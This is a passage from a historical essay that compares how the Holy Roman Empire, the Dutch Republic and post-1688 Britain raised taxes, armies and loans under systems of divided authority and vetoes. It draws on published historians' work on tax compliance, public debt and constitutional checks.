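Religion added another veto. Catholics had a majority in the Diet, and Protestants feared being outvoted. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, therefore let the two sides deliberate separately on religious questions and on any other matter where they could not act as one body. The Diet could then decide only if both sides agreed. The estates seldom used this procedure formally, but either side could threaten to use it.

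### The two courts

Estates could also take their quarrels to court. The Imperial Chamber Court was founded in 1495 along with a ban on private war, and the estates nominated most of its judges. The emperor appointed the members of the other court, the Imperial Aulic Council in Vienna. Subjects could sue their own rulers in these courts, which few subjects elsewhere in Europe could do.

Neither court had soldiers, so neighbouring princes had to enforce the judgments. In Mecklenburg, a duchy on the Baltic, the nobles complained to the Aulic Council that Duke Karl Leopold was taxing them illegally to pay for an army. Troops from Hanover and Brunswick-Wolfenbüttel marched in to enforce the council's orders in 1719. The council suspended the duke from government in 1728, whereas Polish magnates who broke the law faced no comparable enforcement.

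But the system depended on neighbours who were willing to act and stronger than the offender. The strongest princes also reduced the courts' reach by obtaining exemptions from appeals, and Prussia's king secured one for all his lands in the Empire in 1746.

### Paying for a common defence

Each estate owed soldiers to the emperor. The register of 1521 listed 60 horsemen and 277 foot soldiers for electoral Brandenburg, the core of the later Prussian state, and one horseman and four foot soldiers for Marchtal Abbey. The estates agreed to convert these numbers into money at 12 gulden per horseman and 4 per foot soldier, so a month's contribution came to 1,828 gulden for Brandenburg and 28 for Marchtal. The Diet paid for wars against the Ottomans by voting a certain number of these monthly contributions.

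Many estates paid less than they owed. In *The Holy Roman Empire at Bay*, Volckart (2025) used the collectors' accounts to follow seven tax grants between 1566 and 1603 and found that the estates paid on average 72.5% of their dues. Earlier research put the figure at about 88%. Part of the difference comes from how Volckart treats later discounts. For example, the count of Hanau-Münzenberg owed 14,400 gulden, bargained with the emperor and paid 5,600. Volckart counts that as 39% paid, not as a debt settled in full.

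The emperor's lawyer sued estates that did not pay, but he seems to have won only once, and the emperor never sent troops to collect. The register was also badly out of date. It listed a duke of Mase whom nobody could identify and abbeys that the collectors could not find.

Even so, refusal did much less damage in the Empire than in Poland, because an imperial estate could withhold only its own share. The grant of 1594 still brought in 4.5 million gulden, and the frontier in Hungary held.

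Estates closer to the Ottoman frontier tended to pay a larger share. By Volckart's estimate, if an estate 300 kilometres from the frontier paid 90%, a similar one twice as far away would pay 61.5%. But the most threatened estates did not always pay the largest share. Free cities and church rulers each paid about 7 percentage points more than otherwise similar estates, and Lutherans paid almost 9 points more than Catholics.

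Volckart argues that many of those who paid were buying the emperor's favour. Cities wanted better standing in the Diet, where they then had only a consultative vote. Bishops and abbots wanted protection from their Protestant neighbours, and Lutheran princes who had seized church land wanted the emperor to let them keep it. He concludes that the system worked at least partly "by accident". The accounts are good evidence of who paid, though they do not record why.

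Representation at the Diet that had voted the tax was the strongest predictor of payment, and was associated with payment rates 21 percentage points higher. Volckart attributes this to legitimacy, because estates that had taken part found it harder to call the tax invalid. Some of the difference may arise because loyal estates were more likely to attend.

The estates' money also covered only part of the cost. In 1577 Austrian officials expected defending the Hungarian border to cost about 2 million gulden a year. The grant of 1582 raised 2.27 million, payable over five years, which was less than a quarter of the expected cost for that period. The Habsburgs had to find most of the rest from their own lands, loans and foreign allies, so the common defence already depended heavily on one member of the Empire.

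### The reform of 1681

By 1681 the Ottomans were threatening Austria again, and Louis XIV of France was annexing territory along the Empire's western border. In addition to the emperor's own troops, the Diet agreed to raise 40,000 men, made up of 10,000 cavalry, 2,000 dragoons (soldiers who rode to battle and could fight on foot) and 28,000 infantry. It could add 20,000 more in an emergency, and in later wars it voted double or triple the basic levy. The Diet could reduce or disband this army when the danger passed, so it was not permanent.

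Some of the larger princes already had armies and would have preferred to do the fighting themselves while their unarmed neighbours paid for it. That would have left the small estates at their mercy. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Leopold saw this as a threat to his own control of the Empire and sided with the lesser estates, and the reform confirmed that every estate had a right as well as a duty to contribute.

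The ten Imperial Circles, regional groups of estates with their own assemblies, raised and paid the troops. A Circle could form regiments by combining the contingents of dozens of members, some as small as an abbey's five men. The most active Circles were Swabia and Franconia, in the south, where territories were small, no single prince dominated, and France was close. In 1697 six Circles formed an association and promised to keep 60,000 men under arms in wartime and 40,000 in peace, so estates that wanted more protection could organize it without waiting for the rest.

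### Vienna and the conquest of Hungary

The first great test of the new system came in July 1683, when an Ottoman army of perhaps 100,000 men besieged Vienna. The Diet had no time to assemble a full army from the quotas. About 70,000 men came to relieve the city in September, roughly 28,000 of them from the Empire outside the Habsburg lands. Bavaria and Saxony each sent around 10,000, and the Franconian and Swabian Circles together sent about 8,000. The rest were mostly Habsburg troops and Poles under King John III Sobieski. The combined army defeated the Ottomans in one day.

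The allies then went on the offensive and took Buda, the old Hungarian capital, in 1686. In 1699 the Ottomans gave up most of Hungary and Transylvania. This was a remarkable success for an order with so many members. It is weaker evidence that the formal quota system worked, because the Habsburg army and the bigger princes did much of the fighting, and the princes expected something in return. Brandenburg, for example, stayed away from Vienna in 1683. It sent about 8,000 men to Buda three years later, after Leopold had given it a small territory and it had dropped its old claims to parts of Habsburg Silesia.

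In the sixteenth century, weak estates had paid the emperor to protect them, but by the late seventeenth century strong estates were supplying him with soldiers in exchange for rank. The duke of Hanover became an elector in 1692 after promising troops and money. In 1700 Emperor Leopold I agreed to recognize the elector of Brandenburg as a king in Prussia in return for 8,000 men for the coming war with France.

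Hungary lay outside the Empire, so the Diet had no say over the taxes and recruits that the Habsburgs raised there. The victory removed the Empire's main external enemy from its border and also made the Empire's strongest member much stronger.

### How two members outgrew the rest

The Empire's rules limited the emperor's power over the estates far more than they limited an estate's power within its own territory. The settlement of 1648 confirmed the princes' right to make alliances, except against the emperor or the Empire. In 1654 the Diet required subjects to help pay for their rulers' necessary fortresses and garrisons, which made it harder for local assemblies to refuse military taxes. Taxes for the Turkish wars had also helped some estates, which Volckart notes collected more from their subjects than they handed over.

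Most princes were still too poor to become dangerous. Prussia and Austria had the advantage of large lands outside the Empire, in East Prussia and Hungary. By 1740 the Prussian army had about 80,000 men, twice the Empire's basic levy. By 1780 the Prussian and Austrian armies were each larger than even the triple levy of 120,000. Because the Empire relied on its members to enforce its judgments, it could now discipline either state only with the other's help.

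Frederick the Great of Prussia demonstrated this in December 1740. Emperor Charles VI had died that October, leaving the Habsburg lands to his daughter Maria Theresa. Frederick revived claims that his great-grandfather had dropped in 1686 and marched about 27,000 men into Silesia, plainly breaching the ban on private war.

The Empire did nothing effective about Prussia's invasion of Silesia. There was no emperor until January 1742, so nobody could ratify a decision of the Diet. The electors then chose Charles Albert of Bavaria, who was at war with Maria Theresa and allied with Prussia. She ceded most of Silesia that summer. The failure was partly due to the unlucky timing of the previous emperor's death. But Frederick chose that moment because Austria looked weak, and he already had an army that no group of smaller princes could have driven out.

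### Rossbach

In August 1756 Frederick invaded Saxony, another member of the Empire. This time a Habsburg-led majority in the Diet acted fairly quickly. In January 1757 the princes' college voted 60 to 26 for military action against him, and the Diet called up the triple levy, nominally 120,000 men.

Only about 30,000 men assembled that summer. Some estates sent poorly trained men or none at all, but the official total was never realistic, because Austria's share of the troops served in the Austrian army, and Prussia, Hanover and several of their neighbours were on the other side.

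On 5 November 1757, at Rossbach in Saxony, about 22,000 Prussians fought a French and imperial army of around 41,000, about 11,000 of them imperial troops. The allied commanders tried to march round Frederick's flank, but his cavalry and infantry attacked their columns before they could deploy. The battle lasted less than two hours. Frederick lost roughly 550 men and the allies about 10,000, half of them prisoners.

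Bad generalship against a very good opponent explains the defeat at Rossbach at least as well as the Empire's constitution does, although the battle became the standard proof that the imperial army was useless. Most of the beaten army was French, and France was the leading absolutist state in Europe. The imperial army did have real faults. Its contingents had trained separately, their weapons and supplies varied, and many Protestants had little wish to fight a Protestant king. But it stayed in the war and helped the Austrians take Dresden in 1759.

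The political failure was more serious. When Austria tried to have Frederick outlawed, the Protestant estates blocked it by invoking their right to deliberate separately. They had obtained that right to protect a religious minority, but it now protected the most powerful aggressor in the Empire. Frederick kept Silesia in the peace of 1763.

For the next thirty years Austria and Prussia held each other back. Frederick went to war in 1778 to stop Emperor Joseph II from acquiring Bavaria, and in 1785 he organized a league of princes against Joseph's second attempt. This gave the small estates some safety, but only as long as the two large powers remained rivals.

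### A monstrosity or a working order

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf wrote in 1667 that the Empire resembled a monstrosity, partly meaning that it fitted no recognized kind of state. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *What did it mean to belong to the Holy Roman Empire?*, he thought it had declined from a regular kingdom into an irregular one as its rulers lost power and others gained it. Later writers, including Madison, were harsher. They described a country that had enough people and money to frighten all of Europe but could scarcely defend itself because nobody coordinated its parts.

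Peter Wilson has spent much of his career disputing that picture. In *Still a Monstrosity?* (Wilson, 2006), he reviewed the debate over whether the Empire was a state and, if so, what kind. His 2016 history of the Empire argued that dispersed authority was the key to its durability. In *An Empire For Our Times?*, Stollberg-Rilinger, Coy and colleagues debated the book. Jason Coy summarizes its argument that government by negotiation kept the peace for long periods, and that after 1648 the princes preferred to settle disputes in court even though their lands were the most heavily militarized in Europe. Jews, who were second-class subjects everywhere in the Empire, could often appeal for imperial protection against local persecution.

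Joachim Whaley's two-volume *Germany and the Holy Roman Empire* (2012) supports much of this for the period after 1493. He presents the Empire as a legal order that kept adapting and in which hundreds of small territories preserved their rights. Their survival is probably the best evidence for the revisionists, since an abbey with a few villages could exist for centuries beside a duke with several regiments.

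Len Scales, another contributor to the forum, agrees that the Empire worked better than its reputation suggests, but argues that it was later stable partly because it had shrunk. Switzerland, the Netherlands and much of Italy had broken away, which left a more manageable core. The Empire's long survival therefore does not show that consensus could hold all its earlier members together.

Economic evidence also supports the revisionist view. In *Benefits of Empire?*, Chilosi, Schulze and Volckart (2016) collected about 29,000 interest rates that towns paid to lenders between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries. As with rye prices in Poland, small gaps between towns' rates are a sign of a well-connected market, in this case one where lenders can easily move money to wherever it earns more.

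Interest rates consistently differed less between cities in the Empire than between cities in Italy, even though Italian bankers were more sophisticated and the Italian cities in the sample were closer together. By the early seventeenth century, rates in two imperial cities typically differed by 10 to 15%, or roughly half a percentage point with interest at about 4%. Being more than 200 kilometres apart made little difference to the gap.

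Chilosi and colleagues credit the Empire's institutions with part of this. Many towns had similar legal codes and competed for outside lenders, and imperial commissions could take over the finances of an estate about to default. But the best-connected group of cities lay around Lübeck, where the emperor had little influence and the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns, probably mattered more. The largest long-term gains were in the Netherlands, where imperial institutions were weak or absent.

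The result is still evidence that divided authority need not fragment a market. In Poland-Lithuania, trade became more expensive when the Sejm failed, but in the Empire capital moved cheaply between towns under different rulers. This did little for the common defence, because the Empire had no large treasury of its own that could borrow as cheaply as the towns did. Many towns also lost their fiscal independence in the eighteenth century and stopped raising such debts.

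### The redistribution of 1803 and the end in 1806

The rivalry that protected the small estates broke down during the wars against revolutionary France. Prussia made a separate peace in 1795 and took most of northern Germany into neutrality with it. Austria fought on, but in 1797 it too agreed to let France have land on the left bank of the Rhine. Both powers accepted that princes who lost territory there should receive land from other members of the Empire as compensation.

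France and Russia worked out a plan, a committee of the Diet turned it into a resolution in February 1803, and the Diet and the emperor approved it that spring. The resolution abolished 112 estates and gave more than three million people new rulers. Almost all the church territories disappeared, and only six of about fifty free cities kept their independence. Prussia received several times as many people as it had lost, and Baden gained even more relative to its losses.

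The cities and church rulers had been among the most reliable contributors to the Empire's defence in the sixteenth century because they needed its protection most. Majority voting had kept the Diet functioning, but it gave them no veto over their own abolition once the strong members and their foreign patrons had agreed on it. Poland's unanimity rule would have given each of them a veto, but this would probably not have saved them, since France had already beaten the armies that might have enforced it.

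The larger princes who had gained in 1803 needed the Empire less afterwards. Napoleon offered Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden more land and full sovereignty, and they fought on his side when he defeated Austria in 1805. In July 1806 sixteen German princes formed the Confederation of the Rhine under his protection, and on 1 August they announced they were leaving the Empire. Napoleon demanded that Emperor Francis II abdicate. Francis did so on 6 August and released all the estates from their obligations, partly to keep Napoleon from taking the imperial title.

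The fall of the Empire does not prove that a German monarchy would have survived, because France was by then strong enough to defeat centralized states too. It defeated Prussia two months later. But the Empire's members had enough money and organization to raise soldiers. The princes of the new confederation promised Napoleon 63,000 men, over 50% more than the basic levy that the whole Empire had agreed on in 1681.

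## The Dutch Republic: high taxes, many vetoes

The seven Dutch provinces won their independence from Spain in a revolt that began in the 1560s. Their Republic taxed its people more heavily than the absolutist states did, and for most of the seventeenth century it was one of Europe's leading powers. It did so under rules that seemed as likely to cause deadlock as Poland-Lithuania's. One province could block a war or a new tax, and one town could often stop its province from acting. These vetoes alone cannot explain the Republic's later fall, because it had the same ones during its rise.

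### From the town hall to The Hague

Decisions started in the town councils. Their members, the regents, were mostly rich merchants and officials who picked their own colleagues. Each council instructed its deputies to the provincial assembly, called the States. In Holland, the richest province, eighteen towns had a vote each and the nobles shared one. The provincial States instructed their own deputies to the States General in The Hague, where every province had one vote. The Union of Utrecht, the treaty of 1579 that founded the federation, required all seven provinces to agree on war, peace and new taxes. A majority could settle most other business.

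When a proposal went beyond their instructions, deputies had to ask their province, and the province had to ask its towns. A treaty could pass through dozens of councils before anyone ratified it.

Even so, deadlock was less dangerous than in Poland. If the States General failed to agree on something, its other decisions stood, and each province went on collecting its own taxes and paying its own creditors. The Union of Utrecht also named the stadtholders as arbiters of disputes between provinces. A stadtholder was an officer appointed by a province's States, nearly always from the princely House of Orange, and he usually also commanded the army.

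For long periods most provinces had no stadtholder, and the regents bargained until they reached a result everyone could accept. According to an article on the Union of Utrecht in *Bijdragen en Mededelingen betreffende de Geschiedenis der Nederlanden*, a Dutch historical journal, Holland's regents and merchants gave the system its "often amazing virtuosity in the effecting of compromises".

### Who paid

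The provinces divided the cost of the common defence by fixed quotas. George Edmundson, in *The System of Government*, gives the shares they settled on in 1612. Holland paid 57.1%, Friesland 11.4%, Zeeland 11%, Utrecht and Groningen 5.5% each, and Overijssel 3.5%, which leaves about 6% for Gelderland. Holland paid an even larger share of the navy's cost.

Fixed quotas spared the provinces a yearly quarrel over how much each should pay. They also made Holland the natural leader. Holland could not outvote any other province, but the Republic could do little without its money, and it had so much to lose from a defeat that it was willing to pay more than half the total and let the others pay less.

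The economic historian Wantje Fritschy regards this imbalance as one reason the federation lasted. According to Larry Neal's (2018) review of her book on Dutch public finance, she compares the Republic with the European Union and the early United States. Neither had a member nearly as dominant as Holland or developed a comparable system of public finance.

### How a country full of vetoes taxed so heavily

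The tax system grew out of an emergency in the 1570s, when the towns of Holland were fighting for survival against Philip II of Spain and interest rates on public loans reached 30 or 40%. The province stopped paying interest on its old debts and took over two thirds of the towns' excises on beer and wine, which each town had until then controlled itself. In return, the towns could spend the money on the garrisons inside their walls. Everyone seems to have thought this was temporary, but the province kept control after the fighting moved elsewhere. Oscar Gelderblom (2009), in *The Political Economy of the Dutch Republic*, reports that Holland's tax revenue rose tenfold between 1580 and 1650.

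Fritschy (2017), in *Public Finance of the Dutch Republic in Comparative Perspective*, calls this a "tax revolution" and argues that it mattered more than Holland's famous public debt did on its own. As Neal explains her argument, the decisive step was that cities gave up assessing and collecting their own taxes. Holland's 16 to 18 receivers worked independently of the city governments, taking in the taxes and paying the interest on the provincial debt. So the towns, which held vetoes, did surrender an important power when a nearby Spanish army threatened them.

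Reliable taxes allowed Holland to borrow. From shortly after 1600 it sold short-term bonds, called obligations, that it renewed when they expired. Holders could transfer them easily, and Dutch investors came to prefer them to the older annuities. By 1650 Holland owed nearly 80 million guilders in obligations and another 53 million in annuities. In a chapter of the book that Gelderblom edited, Marjolein 't Hart found that the receivers in Amsterdam all came from one family throughout the seventeenth century. The family knew many rich people and placed much of the debt with them privately. Public officials also lent, so some of the men who voted on taxes had savings that depended on the result.

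Jan de Vries, in the same book, shows how thorough the taxation was. From 1596 town magistrates held regular baking trials to measure exactly how much grain went into a standard loaf. They could then tax all the grain a baker used, while other countries taxed a fictitious amount. They set the price of bread to cover the baker's costs and the tax. Since better-off people preferred wheat bread, the magistrates let bakers earn more on it to make up for tiny profits on rye. De Vries thinks the main purpose was to raise as much revenue as possible from the middling groups, not to help the poor, whose rye bread probably still cost 25% more than a similar loaf abroad.

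People put up with high taxes partly because they had some control over them. When the Republic had to pay for another war against France in the 1740s, the town governments of Leiden and Zwolle collected the emergency taxes themselves and largely let taxpayers assess their own wealth. In Zwolle the urban middle class could also veto new taxes. Maarten Prak and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who studied the two towns for the book, found that citizens accepted the new taxes remarkably smoothly. The veto was not essential, since Leiden managed without one, but in Zwolle at least it coexisted with high taxes.

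Karaman and Pamuk's data put the Republic's revenue per head above that of the other eleven states. They note that customs brought in only about 10% of Dutch taxes, so the Dutch system did more than tax a rich country's trade. Monarchy did no better in the neighbouring southern provinces, which stayed under Spanish and later Austrian rule. The cities of Flanders and Brabant refused to give up control of local taxes, and the government could do little about it.

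But the tax revolution was largely confined to Holland. Most inland provinces also introduced excises, but they never raised nearly as much. Holland's towns had merged their taxes into a provincial system, but the seven provinces never merged theirs into a national one. The country had no national debt until 1797 and no national tax base until 1806, after the Republic had ended.

### A treaty in five days

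In January 1668, the regents showed they could also move fast. French troops were conquering the Spanish Netherlands, the buffer between France and the Republic, and the English diplomat William Temple came to The Hague to propose an alliance. Johan de Witt, Holland's chief official, who in practice directed Dutch foreign policy, welcomed the alliance but thought Temple's timetable was impossible. The States General could sign a treaty, he explained, but could not ratify it without consulting the provinces, and deputies who signed without orders might be beheaded if their provinces disapproved. He hoped to complete the formalities in three weeks.

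Temple refused to wait. The French ambassador had assured Louis XIV that he could delay the treaty with bribes, and three weeks of debate in the towns would have given him many people to try to bribe. Temple told de Witt that the deputies would deserve even more to lose their heads if their caution wrecked the alliance.

Temple had his first audience on 18 January, and he and the deputies signed on the 23rd. England and the Republic each promised to send the other forty warships, 6,000 infantry and 400 cavalry if it was attacked, and to push France and Spain to make peace. Sweden joined them, which made it the Triple Alliance. The States General asked the provinces for approval only after the signing. By then the treaty was so popular that nobody dared take the French ambassador's money.

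This episode is good evidence that acting quickly can defeat bribery, since the ambassador needed time to find a town or province he could bribe. It is weaker evidence that the Republic could act quickly whenever it had to. The deputies broke the rule because they were nearly certain that everyone at home agreed with them, and they could hardly have done so for a treaty that divided the provinces.

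The quick decision did not turn out especially well either. The new alliance turned Louis against the Dutch, who had traditionally been allies of France, and England changed sides within about two years.

### The disaster of 1672

The Republic was badly prepared for a French attack on land, partly by choice. In 1650 the stadtholder William II had sent troops against Amsterdam in a quarrel over the size of the army. After he died a few months later, Holland left his office vacant and cut the army, which it now saw as a threat to its liberty. The other provinces were willing to follow its example. In 1665 the bishop of Münster, a minor German prince in English pay, invaded with 18,000 men and devastated parts of the eastern provinces. The Republic had one of the best navies in the world, but its land forces were seven small provincial armies with no common commander.

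The obvious candidate to command them was William II's son, the Prince of Orange, later William III. William Temple describes the quarrel about him in *The crisis of the Dutch Republic*, written in 1673. The States of Holland had let it be known since 1668 that the prince would become captain-general and admiral at about twenty-two, though not stadtholder. As the date came closer, some of Holland's ministers looked for ways to avoid or restrict the promotion, while the other six provinces favoured it. Temple admired the prince, so his account may be unfair to the ministers. Even so, the provinces were still arguing about who should lead the army while Louis was preparing to attack. They appointed William in February 1672, for one campaign.

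France invaded that spring with more than 100,000 men, in alliance with England, Münster and Cologne. Within weeks it had occupied three of the seven provinces. The Dutch opened the dikes and flooded a belt of land to protect Holland. Crowds turned on the regents. In July, Holland and Zeeland made William stadtholder, and in August a mob in The Hague murdered de Witt and his brother.

The Republic survived. The water held up the French, the fleet kept the English from landing, and Spain, the emperor and Brandenburg joined the Dutch side. By the end of 1674 England had made peace and the French had left nearly all the territory they had taken.

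Holland's fear of its own army probably contributed more to this disaster than slow decisions did. The regents were afraid because the last commander had marched on their largest city. They chose a weak army over one that might be used against them, until the French invasion forced them to reverse that choice. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 1747, when France invaded Dutch territory again after another 45 years in which most provinces had no stadtholder. Holland, Zeeland, Utrecht and Overijssel then appointed William IV, who already held the office in the other three provinces. In both crises the Republic created a stronger executive without abolishing its assemblies, but only after the enemy had crossed the border.

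### The debt of 1713

William III became king of England in 1689, and he and his successors fought France for most of the next 24 years with Dutch money and soldiers. The Dutch had financed their earlier wars against England fairly easily because they fought them mostly at sea, but large armies in the southern Netherlands cost far more. By the end of the War of the Spanish Succession in 1713, interest and other debt payments took more than 60% of Holland's tax revenue. In 1715 the Union, the federation's common government, suspended interest payments on its own loans for nine months.

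The provinces had a good opportunity for reform in 1716 and 1717, when they sent delegates to a special assembly. Simon van Slingelandt, the secretary of the federation's executive council, argued there for a stronger council that could make provinces pay what they owed. The delegates agreed on little except a smaller army, and the quotas stayed in place. Gelderblom notes that, apart from minor adjustments such as the cut in Zeeland's share to 9%, the provinces kept the same division of contributions for more than two centuries. A province that paid too little could block any new division, and it had no reason to agree to one.

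Within Holland, by contrast, the government kept adjusting its finances. In 1680 and 1707 it used the detailed records of its finance office to abolish taxes that raised little and introduce better ones. After 1713 it gradually restored its credit, and in the 1760s and 1770s it was borrowing at about 2.5%, still the lowest yield in Europe.

The armed forces did not recover to the same degree. The Republic paid for more than 100,000 soldiers at the height of the war that ended in 1713, and had fewer than 40,000 in 1780. Part of the drop was because the Republic was at peace and wanted to avoid war. But in the 1770s the provinces also disagreed about what to rebuild. The stadtholder and the inland provinces wanted more soldiers, while Amsterdam and its allies wanted warships to protect trade. Each side delayed the other's plan for years, although Holland could have borrowed at 2.5% to pay for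 both.

### Prussia in 1787, France in 1795

Britain attacked in 1780 and did great damage to Dutch shipping over the next four years. According to Gelderblom, the Republic's financial problems became insurmountable during this war, partly because the inland provinces had weak tax systems.

The defeat also discredited the stadtholder, William V. His opponents, who called themselves Patriots, formed armed militias and took over many towns. In June 1787 one militia stopped his wife, Princess Wilhelmina, on her way to The Hague. She was the sister of the king of Prussia, who demanded an apology and then, with British backing, sent about 25,000 men. The Prussians reached Amsterdam and restored William in less than a month, and thousands of Patriots fled abroad, many to France.

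In 1788 Britain and Prussia guaranteed the stadtholder's hereditary position. Poland's neighbours had guaranteed its constitution in much the same way, but Britain and Prussia protected the Republic's strongest executive office rather than a veto. Outside powers wanted a friendly government in The Hague, and in 1787 a strong stadtholder suited them best.

In the winter of 1794–95, a French army crossed the frozen rivers that normally protected the country. Exiled Patriots came with it, and their friends at home took over one town after another before the French arrived. William fled to England in January. The Patriots' new state, the Batavian Republic, had to pay France 100 million guilders and support a French army of occupation.

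Taxes had helped turn people against the old order. Neal, following Fritschy, links the Patriots' revolt to heavy taxes on what urban workers consumed, while wealthy landowners paid fixed direct taxes. Luciano Pezzolo, in another review of Fritschy's book, also describes growing discontent with the burden on the lower classes. But Unger (2022) found in a study of beer taxes that by 1800 the Dutch shared their tax burden more broadly than the British did. Both findings could be true, since people can resent a tax system even if it is fairer than Britain's.

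### Size, blocked reform and lost trade

The simplest explanation of the Dutch decline is that the country was small, with about two million people. Gelderblom points out that England, which copied much of Holland's system of public finance, could raise up to four times as much tax because it had more land and people, and that France had 20 to 25 times as many people as the province of Holland.

A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. Suppose that the Republic collected 20 days' wages per head and France, with about 25 million people, only 10:

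- Republic: 2 million × 20 = 40 million days' wages
- France: 25 million × 10 = 250 million days' wages

To match France, the Dutch would have had to collect 125 days' wages per person each year. Measuring in days' wages overstates the gap, because Dutch wages were higher and a day's wage hired more soldiers abroad, but the gap was still far too large for better institutions to close.

We can test the effect of blocked reform in a similar way. In the eighteenth century Holland had roughly two fifths of the population and paid about 57% of the common budget, so a Hollander contributed about twice as much per head as someone in the other provinces. If the other six had paid at Holland's rate, the budget would have grown by about 43%. This estimate overstates the gain in one respect, because the inland provinces were poorer, and understates it in another, because it assumes that they already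 paid their quotas in full. An extra 43% would have bought a much better army and navy but would not have made the Republic a match for France or Britain.

Historians disagree about how rigid the Republic was. Gelderblom warns against assuming that its institutions became rigid after the Golden Age, since Holland often reorganized its taxes and debts, though he notes that van Zanden and others judge the eighteenth-century finances less favorably. Fritschy also stresses the provinces' "fiscal resilience", but Pezzolo wishes she had said more about how vested interests influenced governments' choices, which is where the vetoes would have done their harm. Holland's resilience does little to explain why the seven provinces could not agree on a common tax.

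The third possible cause is the economy. In the eighteenth century agriculture stagnated, and the Republic's European trade and manufactures declined as other countries competed harder and protected their own producers. Colonial trade continued to thrive. Since customs made up only a tenth of taxes, lost trade did little direct harm to the treasury, but people who earn less also spend less on taxed goods. The government could cope when one source of revenue shrank, as it did with beer. Unger found that Holland's income from beer taxes went into a long decline after 1650, and the province turned to other taxes.

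Foreign writers of the time mostly blamed Dutch decline on the country's small territory and growing competition. Few blamed the state, though Adam Smith worried about its high taxes. On that view, the wars did lasting economic damage because their debts kept taxes high long after the fighting stopped.

Its small size seems to best explain why the Republic stopped being a great power. It was bound to fall behind once larger countries learned to tax and borrow nearly as well as it did, and Britain managed this with a single parliament. The vetoes better explain why Dutch defences were so poor for such a rich country, and why the provinces left the problem unsolved for eighty years after 1713.

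Later events support this view. The Batavian Republic abolished the provinces' sovereignty in 1798 and finally introduced national taxes in 1806. The same year, Napoleon turned the country into a kingdom for his brother Louis, and in 1810 he annexed it.

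## Britain after 1688: a checked state that outspent France

William III, the Dutch stadtholder, invaded England in 1688 and became its king in 1689 after James II fled. Parliament gave him the crown, but he needed its consent to levy taxes or to keep an army in peacetime. Louis XIV of France ruled without a national assembly and had about four times as many subjects. Yet between 1689 and 1815 England (Great Britain after its 1707 union with Scotland) fought seven major wars against France and clearly lost only the one over American independence. Britain is therefore the main counterexample to the idea that checks weaken a state against its rivals.

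### Why lenders distrusted an unchecked king

In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They then went several years without interest and did not get their money back until 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payments on more than £1 million of debt. Nobody could force a king to pay, so investors lent him small sums for short periods, or lent only under threat.

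*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes this as a problem of credible commitment. A ruler's promise is credible if lenders can see that he will be unable to break it, or will lose by doing so. A king who hopes to borrow again has some reason to pay his debts. But that reason weakens in a war in which he may lose his throne, which is also when he most needs to borrow.

On their account, the settlement after 1688 solved the problem by taking away the king's power to change the terms alone. It worked in four steps:

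1. Parliament voted a new tax and reserved the proceeds for the interest on a particular loan.
2. The king could not cancel the tax or rewrite the loan without Parliament, where wealthy people had representatives. He also lost the power to dismiss judges who ruled against him.
3. Investors therefore thought default less likely, so they lent more, for longer and eventually at lower rates.
4. Lower rates allowed the same tax to support a larger debt.

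Suppose a lender can earn 4% safely elsewhere and sees a 10% chance that the king will pay nothing back after a year. To do equally well on average, he has to charge the king almost 16% (1.04 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.156). If he puts the chance at 1%, about 5% is enough. In March 1694 the government borrowed £1 million at 14%, or £140,000 a year in interest. At the 3% it paid in 1731, the same £140,000 would have covered the interest on nearly £4.7 million.

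The Bank of England, founded in 1694, strengthened the promise. Its first shareholders lent the government £1.2 million at 8% and received the right to form a bank. Investors took a third of the loan on the first day and all of it within two weeks, faster than the founders had expected. The Bank handled the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest, it would have endangered the institution that was supplying it with cash.

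North and Weingast's figures show how quickly the debt grew:

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new long-term loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | About £1 million | No such loans |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 8% to 14% (1693–94) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |

Most of the first increase paid for the Nine Years War against France, which ended in 1697. Annual government spending rose from £1.8 million to £7.9 million over those nine years, and the debt grew from 2 or 3% of national income to about 40%.

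### A short financial leash

In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), Gary Cox agrees that 1688 was a turning point but explains it differently. He points out that a veto protects lenders against a decision to cheat them but cannot prevent every default. If a tax yields too little to pay the interest, the king and Parliament must both approve a new one, and either can cause a default by refusing.

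Cox thinks the important change was that Parliament granted taxes for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life. William got the customs for six months, then for another six, and later for terms of one, four and five years. If the king and Parliament failed to agree, his income lapsed, so he had to keep bargaining.

To measure this, Cox calculates how much of a king's income Parliament could end, and counts money less the later the cut would come. If *P* is the permanent revenue, *T* the revenue that expires after *n* years and *r* the yearly discount rate, the share is:

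T(1 + r)^−n ÷ (P + T)

William's total revenue was about £2.9 million, of which £2.2 million could expire within a year. Discounted by one year at 10%, that £2.2 million is worth £2.0 million, or 69% of total revenue. The equivalent share for James II was 7%.

After 1688, a more powerful Parliament granted the crown far more money than before. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and declined slightly over that period. They had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. Parliament could now specify what the money was for, audit the accounts and cut the king off if he misused it, so it had less reason to keep him poor. The nobles of Poland-Lithuania also had a veto over taxes, but when they suspected their king they could do little except refuse him.

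### The excise and the navy

Parliament relied on officials to collect the taxes it voted, and the historian John Brewer, who introduced the term "fiscal-military state" in *The Sinews of Power*, emphasized their role. Producers paid the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, and passed it on to their customers. The University of Warwick's *Alcohol and the fiscal military state* quotes Brewer's judgement that the English excise was closer to Max Weber's idea of a bureaucracy than any other government agency in eighteenth-century Europe. Excise officers entered by examination and worked across the whole country. France instead used private tax farmers until the Revolution, and granted so many exemptions that it struggled to raise more.

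Gennaioli and Voth estimate that English taxes per head rose from 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages in 1500 to 15.5 in 1780. Britain outspent France most clearly per head, but it did not necessarily raise more tax in total. If the English figure applied to all of Great Britain's roughly nine million people, they paid about 140 million days' wages a year, well short of the 250 million estimated earlier for France. Higher British wages closed much of the gap, but Britain also needed to borrow to keep up in wartime.

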